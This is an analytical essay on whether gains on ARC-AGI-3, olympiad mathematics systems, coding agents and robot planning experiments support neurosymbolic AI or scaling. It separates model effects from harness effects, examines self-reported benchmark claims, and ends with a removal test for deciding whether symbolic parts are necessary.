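ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The system sees a picture on a 64-by-64 grid and a list of possible actions, but it is not told what the actions do or how to win. It has to work out both by trying actions and watching what changes, and then reach the goal. Each level adds to the rules of the last.

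A brute-force player could solve many such games by trying everything, so the score punishes wasted moves. If people who met the game for the first time needed h actions on a level and the system needs a, it earns

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a ceiling, and nothing if it never finishes. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. In a game of six levels the weights add up to 21, so a system that completes only the first level, however quickly, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. Completing the first four at human speed gives 10/21, or 48%.

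Squaring the action ratio makes the scores harder to interpret. A score of 30% could come from a system that finishes every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or from one that plays perfectly but gets stuck halfway. Squaring also exaggerates some improvements, because halving the number of actions can quadruple the score even when the system completes the same levels.

The strongest models did badly on the games at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize verified all three game scores on the semi-private set. Skill at the grid puzzles did not carry over by itself to unfamiliar games.

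In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize looked at how two earlier models went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 found local effects quickly. In one game it recognised almost at once that the board contained a mirror, and it completed the first level, but then relied on a distorted version of the rule in the second. ARC Prize calls this wrong compression, and says that GPT-5.5 failed to compress its observations into a rule at all. If this diagnosis is right, the models lacked a short, correct and general description of the game, which program synthesis is supposed to provide.

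### Writing the game as a program

Schema is a harness built on that idea. A language model first turns the picture into objects and relations, then writes a program to predict what each action does to them. Schema runs the program against the moves already made, and the model revises it if a prediction is wrong. The model can then try out plans in its own copy of the game, without using moves in the real one.

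Schema's developers claim 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a passage from the announcement that Hacker News user westurner quotes. Compared with the verified 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, these scores seem to make a strong case for writing programs.

The two figures differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The 25 public games are an easier demonstration set, and ARC Prize advises against using them to judge generality. The developers measured their own score. They ran each game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, which can raise the average but not lower it. The games were also public, so the developers and the models could have learned about them beforehand.

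That last danger has already occurred. A harness developed around a handful of public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) provides the controlled comparison that Schema lacks. Rodionov had built a similar system and wanted to know which parts contributed to its performance. He compared four versions, all of which used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with files, a command line and Python. The simplest had to keep only a written description of the game. The second also had to keep a working program of the game, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had to run a checker that replayed every recorded move and required all 4,096 cells of each predicted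 picture to be correct.

With GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the four versions scored 72.5%, 69.7%, 73.1% and 74.8%. At a lower setting, the version with only a written description scored nearly eight points higher than the one that had to maintain a program. The fully checked version scored highest in all four combinations of model and setting, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the simplest version. Changing the model or allowing more reasoning often affected scores more than changing the version. The average across the four versions rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at the lower setting to 73% with GPT-5.5 at the higher one.

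Rodionov then repeated the two extreme versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, so one model's results can be compared across very different setups on the same 25 public games.

| What surrounds GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original harness | About 13% | Implied by OpenAI's figures |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Coding agent with written notes | 96.0% | Rodionov |
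| Coding agent with a checked program | 98.8% | Rodionov |
| Schema | 95.35% | Schema's developers |

The second row comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran after the low score puzzled its staff. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes turning on two features that the company's products use. One keeps the model's earlier chain of thought available on later moves. The other, compaction, summarizes a long conversation when it no longer fits in the context window. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI reports tripled scores on the public set, and 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so those two figures evidently come from different sets of games, and the comparison with Opus 5 doesn't show which model is better.

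In the table, the step from 38% to 96% is far larger than the step from written notes to a checked program. Requiring the model to write the game as code added about three points at its highest setting. At the next setting down, it added 6.6 points, and only the version with the program finished all 183 levels. A testable program seems to help most when the model performs worse without one.

Rodionov's simplest version could still write and discard short Python scripts, so his experiment measures the value of keeping a program of the whole game but doesn't show how the agent would do without any code. He ran each game once per version, so differences of a few points are uncertain. The fully checked version scored 4.8% on one game that it had solved perfectly with a different setting, apparently because it settled early on a wrong idea. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the games, so it could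 have recognised one by sight even though Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agent.

An agent with code and memory can still score poorly if its network can't use them well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a May 2026 test in which the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to the public games and gave it both. OpenClaw scored 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912. By the summer, general agents were scoring close to the maximum with little special preparation. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that it achieved a nearly perfect score on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts without being told which ones to write.

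The 2026 ARC Prize contest, which requires entries to run on limited hardware without commercial models, offers similar evidence. ARC Prize gave its first interim awards for entries submitted by 30 June. In the winning entry, from the company Tufa Labs, an open model with 27 billion parameters writes and runs Python as it plays. In the second- and third-place entries, a model sees pictures of the board and chooses the next move without writing code. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model worse and that the gains came from better models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The third-place entry can generate and compare several candidate moves, but its best run had all the machinery for this switched off. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give the scores, so we can't tell how much writing code helped the winner.

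### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results are on the semi-private games, which makes the question of public games less pressing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations, much as in OpenAI's experiment with the earlier model.

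| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra keeps only its notes, thinking longer raises its score a lot. When its reasoning is preserved, it scores near the ceiling at every setting shown, and the remaining differences are too small to be meaningful. The adapter that preserves the reasoning adds 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium, one of the largest harness effects on record. It works by giving the network more of its own earlier thoughts. It has no search algorithm, programming language or answer checker, so anyone who counts the harness as the symbolic half of a hybrid has to explain what is symbolic about this one.

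OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% and says that the model saturates the benchmark. ARC Prize reports both scores. The lower one is a fairer basis for comparing models from different companies, because they can all use the same harness, while the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do in practice. Chollet told The Decoder in July that using different settings for different providers could create a parity problem, but that he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

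Two other companies' models now score about as high as OpenAI's Astra. ARC Prize's list of results has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, though it doesn't give the harness for these scores. Still, the three companies presumably used different training methods, so scores this high probably don't depend on a secret OpenAI technique.

### Astra's shorthand

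ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", which is the most interesting part of its report for the argument about hybrids. Astra wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented a shorthand, which ARC Prize calls a domain-specific language, to track the state of the game and plan its moves.

Such notes might look like this invented example, in which a player moves around a board with a gate:

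```
P=(r,c)   K=0   G=shut
R: c+1 unless wall
on key: K=1
K=1 & touch G -> G=open
plan: R R D (key) U R R (gate)
```

The first line records the player's position, whether the player has the key and whether the gate is shut. The next three lines give the effects of moving right, reaching the key and touching the gate with the key. The last line is a plan. These five lines replace a long history of pictures, and the rules still apply on the next level, where the key is somewhere else.

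Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which couldn't compress a game's rules, scored below 1%. Opus 5, which began to use algebra, scored 30%, and the model with its own shorthand scored 63% or more. This suggests that compact notation may help, but the models differ in many other ways, and a better player will usually have better notes, whether or not the notes improve its play.

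ARC Prize observed the text Astra writes, but not how Astra uses it, and there are at least two possibilities. Astra may work out what a move will do by reading its written rules and applying them one by one, as a person works through algebra on paper. The notes would then be part of how it reasons, and a mistake in them would lead to a wrong move. Or the network may already represent the game's rules in its internal activity, so that the notes are mainly a summary for later. The Standard harness would encourage such summaries even in a model that didn't need symbols to think, because anything the model doesn't write down is lost.

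To tell these apart, researchers could change one rule in the notes, so that the key no longer opens the gate, and see whether Astra plans a different route. They could also translate the shorthand into ordinary sentences with the same content and see whether Astra's score falls. ARC Prize's report describes neither test. The nearest substitute is Rodionov's comparison, in which an earlier model did almost as well with a written description as with a checked program. This suggests that having the right rules matters more than the form the model keeps them in.

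It also matters whether anything besides the network applies the rules. When Schema runs a program, ordinary software computes the next picture correctly even if the program is a thousand lines long. ARC Prize defines its two harnesses by what information a model can retain, and neither definition mentions running code. If no software ran Astra's shorthand, the network had to carry out every step itself and could make a mistake at any of them, which this report would class as internal search with very good notes. If software ran some of it, Astra was acting as a program-writing model.

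We also don't know where the habit came from. OpenAI says that Astra builds on work in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no details. Reinforcement learning could have produced the shorthand unintentionally, because short notes leave more room for thinking and accurate ones lead to more reward. OpenAI might equally have trained the model on examples of symbolic notation, or rewarded it directly for writing rules. Gradient descent would have arrived at something like symbolic modelling by itself only if the shorthand was unintended, since otherwise people would have supplied the idea.

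## Whether mathematics systems and coding agents are already hybrids

Outsiders can't switch off the symbolic part of Astra, if it has one. The mathematics systems of 2024 are easier to judge because their symbolic part was a separate program, which researchers could run and score on its own.

### AlphaGeometry

A geometry proof often depends on a point that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If we add D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. The hard part is choosing D, because there are infinitely many points one could add, and the steps after that are routine.

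*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules, together with algebra on angles, ratios and lengths, until it can derive nothing more. If the conclusion isn't among the results, the language model adds one point to the diagram and the engine runs again. The search follows up to 512 sequences of added points at once.

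The engine also produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them and traced each resulting fact back to the steps needed to prove it. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the result, that point became an example of a useful addition. This gave them 100 million machine-generated proofs, about nine million of which used added points.

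AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. That was close to the average for gold medallists, while its symbolic engine alone solved 14. For almost two years this looked like good evidence that the language model and the symbolic engine needed each other.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the network. They rewrote the engine to run about twenty times faster and added points at random, then tried simple rules that favour special points, such as one where three lines happen to meet.

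| Where the added points came from | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No added points | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Older hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's trained network | 25 |
| Random choice, with the faster engine | 25 |
| New hand-written rules, with the faster engine | 28 |

(Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.) Here again, more searching makes up for worse guessing, since an engine that can test twenty times as many points doesn't need such good guesses. AlphaGeometry was a hybrid, but a random number generator could replace its neural half on these problems.

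The 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, and older symbolic methods solve more of them than Trinh and colleagues found. They credited Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations, with ten problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) repeated the test, and Duan and colleagues report that the method solved 15 alone and 27 combined with AlphaGeometry.

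Harder collections have been kinder to the network, though it is difficult to say how much. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the second version solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. It has a stronger language model, based on Google's Gemini, but also a richer formal language, which can express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The first version therefore solved 54/66, or 82%, of the problems it could express. At that rate, the richer language alone would have raised the total to 72%, which is 18 of the 30 points gained. (The estimate is generous if the newly expressible problems are harder than the rest.)

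*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a language-model agent that did slightly better than AlphaGeometry2. It solved 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems after training on 13,000 examples, a tiny fraction of AlphaGeometry2's data. Most of the problems it failed need calculations that this kind of symbolic engine can't express, so the engine now limits the system more than the network does.

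### AlphaProof and Lean

DeepMind built AlphaProof for algebra and number theory. It works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a finished proof only if every step follows. People usually build a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of statements still to prove. For instance, to show that some prime is larger than a given number n, one tactic can introduce p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which leaves them to prove that p is larger than n.

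In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving as a game like those AlphaZero learned. A three-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a tree search follows the promising ones. Each tactic subtracts one point. When a proof splits into several parts that must all be proved, the software scores the split by its longest branch. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the value is −7, rather than the −10 that adding them would give.

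AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Most of its skill came afterwards, from reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, which a Gemini model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Bad translations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

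At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the contest, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. They needed days of computation, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

During training, the network came to do much of the work that search had done. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of tree search, a rate earlier versions couldn't reach with far more steps. Extra search helped the finished network less. Increasing search time on one chip from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, added a little over ten percentage points on two benchmarks, or about 1.2 points per doubling. Hubert and colleagues gained another 15 points with test-time training, in which the system trained on variants of the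 problem it was trying to solve. This took far more compute, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the proof checker Lean, and within the students' time limit. The contest's own markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Harmonic, a start-up, also solved five of the six, but its system, Aristotle, used Lean.

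During the contest, a chain of thought replaced AlphaProof's tree search, but people, not Lean's kernel, checked the proofs, so the results do not establish that the networks had absorbed the symbolic part. Lean may also have marked some of the practice problems, since neither company has explained its training in enough detail to rule this out. AlphaProof offers evidence that a network can learn to do without much of the search, but there is no comparable evidence that one can learn to check proofs as reliably as the kernel does.

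Reliable checking matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 unsolved problems and gets ten right. A checker that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about 60 proofs, of which 50 are wrong, and someone will have to read them all to find the ten correct ones. At an olympiad, where five answers in six are right, only about 1% of the answers the same checker passed would be wrong.

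Mathematicians working on open problems still use Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to settle problem 728 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and the final proof was in Lean. The language model can search for an argument by any method, and Lean only has to verify the result. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine had a larger role, because it found most of each proof itself.

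Lean also can't verify what nobody has translated into it. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks, listed in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, is turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten.

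### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps its evolutionary search outside the Gemini models. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate, and the models receive these scores as input when they write new versions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7², or 49, for the 4×4 case.

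When DeepMind removed the evolutionary search from the system, so that the model had to keep starting from the same program, results got worse. They also got worse with a smaller model. This suggests that the search and the model both contributed, at least on the problems DeepMind chose. The search can keep many more candidates than a model can read at once, but it needs a program that can score the answers, and few tasks come with one.

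AlphaEvolve is therefore still a hybrid by almost any definition. A later project with Terence Tao and other mathematicians combined all these arrangements on a single problem about Kakeya sets over finite fields. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a Gemini reasoning model proved in ordinary language that it worked, and AlphaProof formalized a proof in Lean.

### What Claude Code's source contains

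Marcus believes that such systems prove him right. Across several posts, he argues that today's best AI products contain symbolic code, that this code caused their recent gains, and that the gains therefore vindicate neurosymbolic AI rather than scaling.

Marcus made the general case in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. OpenAI had given its models a code interpreter in 2023, which let them write and run Python. Python is a clear example of a symbolic system, and Marcus quotes Chollet's view that combining it with a language model is "obviously" neurosymbolic.

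After Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026, Marcus found a function in it that was 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. The function was ordinary code that specified what to do in each case, with no neural network. Marcus saw it as evidence that the methods of classical AI were at the centre of Anthropic's most successful product, but many programmers thought the function was just badly written.

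The code is symbolic, but so is nearly all software. One reader objected that, by this standard, checking a username and password when someone logs into ChatGPT would also be neurosymbolic. Marcus's own usage invites this objection, because he suspects that GPT-4 was no longer a pure language model on the grounds that its guardrails probably included symbolic filters. A filter that blocks some answers doesn't make the other answers more intelligent.

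A more useful definition would count only symbolic parts that contain or discover information about the problem being solved. AlphaGeometry's engine contains theorems, and AlphaEvolve's pool contains partial solutions. In a coding agent, the tests a program must pass also qualify, because they specify what the program should do. A branch that decides whether to ask permission before deleting a file does not qualify, because it would be the same for any task. By this definition, Claude Code is a hybrid because it runs code and tests, and the 486 branches contribute little to that classification.

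### Separating the model from the harness

Marcus cites systems that do better with tools than without as evidence that symbolic parts caused the gains. Apple researchers found that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, when they had to write out all 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves for eight discs. Models such as o3 did much better when other researchers let them write code. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% on a hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 39% with them, although the tools included web search, which supplies facts rather than reasoning.

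These comparisons show that tools help a given model, but not what produced the year-to-year progress, because the model was changing too. Finding that out requires holding either the model or the tools fixed.

SWE-agent (2024) tested how much the harness matters in coding. It gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 problems from real software projects. The model solved 11% of them with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent's special commands, so changing the harness added 7 percentage points. The same team later wrote an agent of about a hundred lines that gives the model only a command line, and ran it with many models on a different set of 500 problems. GPT-4o solved about 22% and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, solved about 74%, so changing the model added about 52 points.

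Some of the newer model's lead may come from training on the public solutions. The result shows that a simple harness was enough for most of the gain, but not that symbolic tools are useless, since both models could run code. Developers also train newer models on coding tasks that software marks automatically. Part of the improvement inside the network may therefore come from symbolic checks during training, which is a better argument for Marcus's view than the leaked function.

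Sometimes, though, the symbolic component matters more than the size of the neural network. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks in which a vision-language model picks out the relevant facts from images and a tree search plans the actions, using an explicit model of what each action does. Across model sizes, the agent succeeded in 94.5 to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8% in another. A small model with the planner beat a much larger one without it. Network size hardly mattered because explicit rules covered everything an action could do in these simulators, whereas nobody can write such rules for a large software project.

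When model and harness both matter, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. On ARC-AGI-3, Hacker News user intenex quotes an estimate from the scorecard that the Provider Adapter would raise GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8% to roughly 30%. For Astra, ARC Prize measured a rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. Of the 92-point gain from Sol without the harness to Astra with it, the harness accounts for about 22 points if it is added before the model is changed and about 37 if it is added afterward.

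Companies seldom publish even this much. OpenAI advertises that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, but the company updated the model and its Codex harness together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from each.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

Marcus's favourite recent experiment is in *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), which compared a hybrid with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Each system had to play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, using a simulated robot arm.

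The researchers fine-tuned π0, an openly available VLA, on 300 recorded episodes, half of them complete games with three blocks. One version received only the instruction to play, while another received a correct plan one step at a time. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a game. From these demonstrations and some human labelling, it inferred rules for which moves are possible. At test time, a classical planner found the sequence of moves, an object detector located the blocks, and small networks controlled the arm.

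| | Hybrid | VLA alone | VLA with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The hybrid trained in 34 minutes and the VLA in more than a day and a half. The energy figures for the VLA cover only fine-tuning and exclude the much larger amount used to build π0.

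Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, counts the results as support for the Apple team's finding that neural networks plan badly. The numbers in the table point instead to errors of movement. Three blocks take seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, all seven succeed with probability 0.87⁷, or 38%, close to the 34% observed. For the hybrid, 0.99⁷ is 93%, and it scored 95%. Errors of movement alone could therefore account for nearly the whole gap with three blocks. Duggan and colleagues say that the failures were mainly of this kind, such as missed grasps.

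The version with a correct plan is the best check on this. It had no planning to do but never finished a game. The symbolic planner didn't help because the network couldn't carry out the plan. Duggan and colleagues hadn't expected this result, and they suggest that the variety of the network's training commands may have made it less precise.

With four blocks, the VLA failed at more than movement. It repeated the opening it had learned for three blocks, which puts the top block in the wrong place. The version given a correct plan made the same mistake. The hybrid's planner handles four blocks as easily as three. This is evidence for using explicit rules, but it comes from one puzzle with unusually simple rules.

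The two systems also differ in far more than the planner. The hybrid has its own object detector and receives positions relative to the robot's hand, which makes precise movement easier. The VLA's training used a default conversion intended for another kind of data, although Duggan and colleagues report that switching it off didn't change the pattern. They also asked GPT-5 to plan the games from pictures. It took about a minute per plan, and 84% of its plans were optimal, compared with none from two much smaller models. A large enough network can evidently do much of the planning too.

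Experiments on physical robots have found smaller advantages. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports 60% success for a hybrid and 40% for an ordinary VLA, over 100 trials each of picking up, moving and placing objects. *SkipVLA* (2026) adds classical planning to existing VLAs, which isolates the planner's effect better because the network stays the same. Adding the planner cut energy use in successful trials by 29% with one network and 52% with another. These are useful savings, but in Duggan's simulation the hybrid used about a tenth of the energy.

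Marcus concedes that Duggan's hybrid is purpose-built, whereas he wants a general system that can work out the right structure for each occasion.

### What the gains vindicate

Marcus is right against some of his opponents. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2018 that recent progress came from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside", and compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine. But AlphaProof and every agent that runs Python contain such programs. Marcus also argued in 2022 that adding data and computation to pre-training would not be enough by itself, and developers have since added much else.

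He goes further and concludes that the gains support neurosymbolic AI *instead of* scaling. This argument relies on two meanings of "neurosymbolic". In the broad sense, which covers any ordinary code around a network, the best products are neurosymbolic, but there is no reason to think that most of this code made them better. In the narrow sense, which covers only symbolic parts that help to solve the problem, those parts did cause some of the gains, but in coding, the best-measured case, a better network caused more. Python existed long before language models, but giving GPT-2 an interpreter in 2019 would have achieved almost nothing, because GPT-2 couldn't write useful programs.

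In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Scott Alexander pointed out that Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT models got wrong, and that later models got most of them right. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw no sign that the underlying problem had gone away. He described GPT-2 as a pure language model, and he has not attributed GPT-3's improvement to symbolic tools. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 report on people who favour other approaches, still found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

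On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds symbolic models of the world. He cites the notes Astra kept in one game, which record the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. These symbols are much closer to what he has advocated than the branches in Claude Code are, because they describe the problem itself. They support his view that reasoning benefits from explicit symbols, but because a neural network wrote them, they may also weaken the case for building the symbols in by hand.

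Marcus labels the post very tentative and says the key question is how robust the ability is. His bet with Brundage will help answer that question, since its ten tasks include learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The bet won't settle whether hybrid designs are responsible for any success, because it is about what AI can do by the end of 2027, however it is built.

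## Whether a hybrid's success would confirm or refute the theses

Marcus took Astra's notes as a vindication, but someone who favours scaling could equally credit the network that wrote them. If a hybrid reached AGI, people would have the same dispute with much more at stake. They could argue that its success confirmed the broad prosaic thesis, that it refuted the thesis, or that the disagreement was mostly about words.

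### Argument 1: success confirms the broad thesis

1. The neural network does the hard part of the hybrid's work.
2. The other parts, such as search and running code, are old techniques.
3. If deep learning does the hard part and everything else is old, AGI has come from deep learning with ordinary refinements.

The network's contribution to performance varies a great deal between hybrids. In coding agents, changing the model mattered far more than changing the harness. In AlphaGeometry, random guessing did as well as the trained network once the symbolic engine ran twenty times faster. In Ouellette's experiment, search raised the same network's score from 10% to 80%, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for the 80% between the network and the search. Someone would therefore have to check whether the first premise is true of the system that reaches AGI.

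Search is old, but so are the basic parts of deep learning. Slides from IBM Research trace the history of the artificial neuron from the 1950s to the development of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradients, in the 1970s and 1980s. If age were enough to make a technique an ordinary refinement of deep learning, an AGI built from program search alone, with no network in it, would also confirm the thesis. A part's age can show that it is not a new idea, which matters for Christiano's definition, but it doesn't make the part deep learning.

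The third premise therefore holds only for people who listed search as an ingredient in advance. Anyone who did so after AlphaGo can fairly claim a hybrid of that type as a success.

### Argument 2: success refutes the broad thesis

1. According to the broad thesis, deep learning is enough for AGI.
2. The hybrid contains a part that is not deep learning.
3. So deep learning was not enough.

This argument threatens a form of the thesis that some people have held. In 2015 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, ended an article in Nature by calling for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Marcus recalls this in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. A hybrid AGI that manipulated symbols by rule would be awkward for anyone who still hoped for that replacement.

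Whether the hybrid contains something other than deep learning depends on the definition of deep learning. *5 Facts about Deep Learning and Neural Networks* quotes Chollet describing neural networks as chains of differentiable functions trained with gradient descent. A tree search doesn't fit that description, but neither does the way a chatbot picks each token, which is a discrete choice that no gradient passes through. A definition strict enough to exclude every hybrid would also exclude ordinary chatbots, which few people on either side want.

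Even under the strict definition, a hybrid's success wouldn't refute the theses. It would show that the hybrid is sufficient for AGI, but not that its symbolic part was necessary.

### From "it worked" to "it was needed"

Results at the mathematics olympiad show how quickly this inference can go wrong. In 2024, AI using tree search and Lean reached a silver-medal score, which could have suggested that systems needed both to do well. A year later, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language.

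People still draw conclusions of this kind. Liao and colleagues call multi-agent systems "necessary", but they derive only an advantage in efficiency. They estimate that a single model's error on a problem with D dimensions falls with the number of examples N as N^(−1/D), while the error of specialists that each handle only d dimensions falls as N^(−1/d). Ignoring constants, a single model needs ten billion examples to reach an error of 0.1 if D is 10, while specialists need a thousand if d is 3. That would be an enormous saving, but ten billion examples are within reach of companies that train on trillions of tokens.

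Marcus wrote in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that three ideas from classical symbol manipulation are "indispensable". In a May post, Marcus (2026) said the laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools vindicated his view that such tools "have to be part of the solution". Their use is good evidence that the tools help. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the more defensible claim that hybrids are the most promising path, which can be true even if other paths might also work.

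Many researchers believe that symbolic methods are necessary. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that in a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Most thought that AI would also need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. Their informed opinion deserves some weight, but it can't substitute for experimental evidence.

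The claim "deep learning will reach AGI" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the first AGI will be a deep learning system, which a hybrid that falls outside deep learning would refute by reaching AGI first. It can also mean that deep learning would reach AGI if people kept working on it. The hybrid's success would neither confirm nor refute this second claim, and might leave it permanently undecided, since people would have less reason to keep trying.

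### The removal test

The symbolic part could be shown to be necessary if deep learning alone made no progress on an ability that AGI requires over several generations of networks, each with far more computation and data than the last. Such a stall would be hard to observe now because developers improve models and tools together. It might also mean only that the money or the data had run out.

The alternative is to take the symbolic part out of a working system and try to make up the loss with more computation. If S is a system's score and C is the computation it uses, the question is whether some factor m satisfies

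S_network(m · C) = S_hybrid(C)

Suppose deep learning alone would need m times the resources to match the hybrid. If m is 10, the symbolic part makes the system much more efficient, but deep learning could have matched it without that part. If no m is large enough, the symbolic part was necessary.

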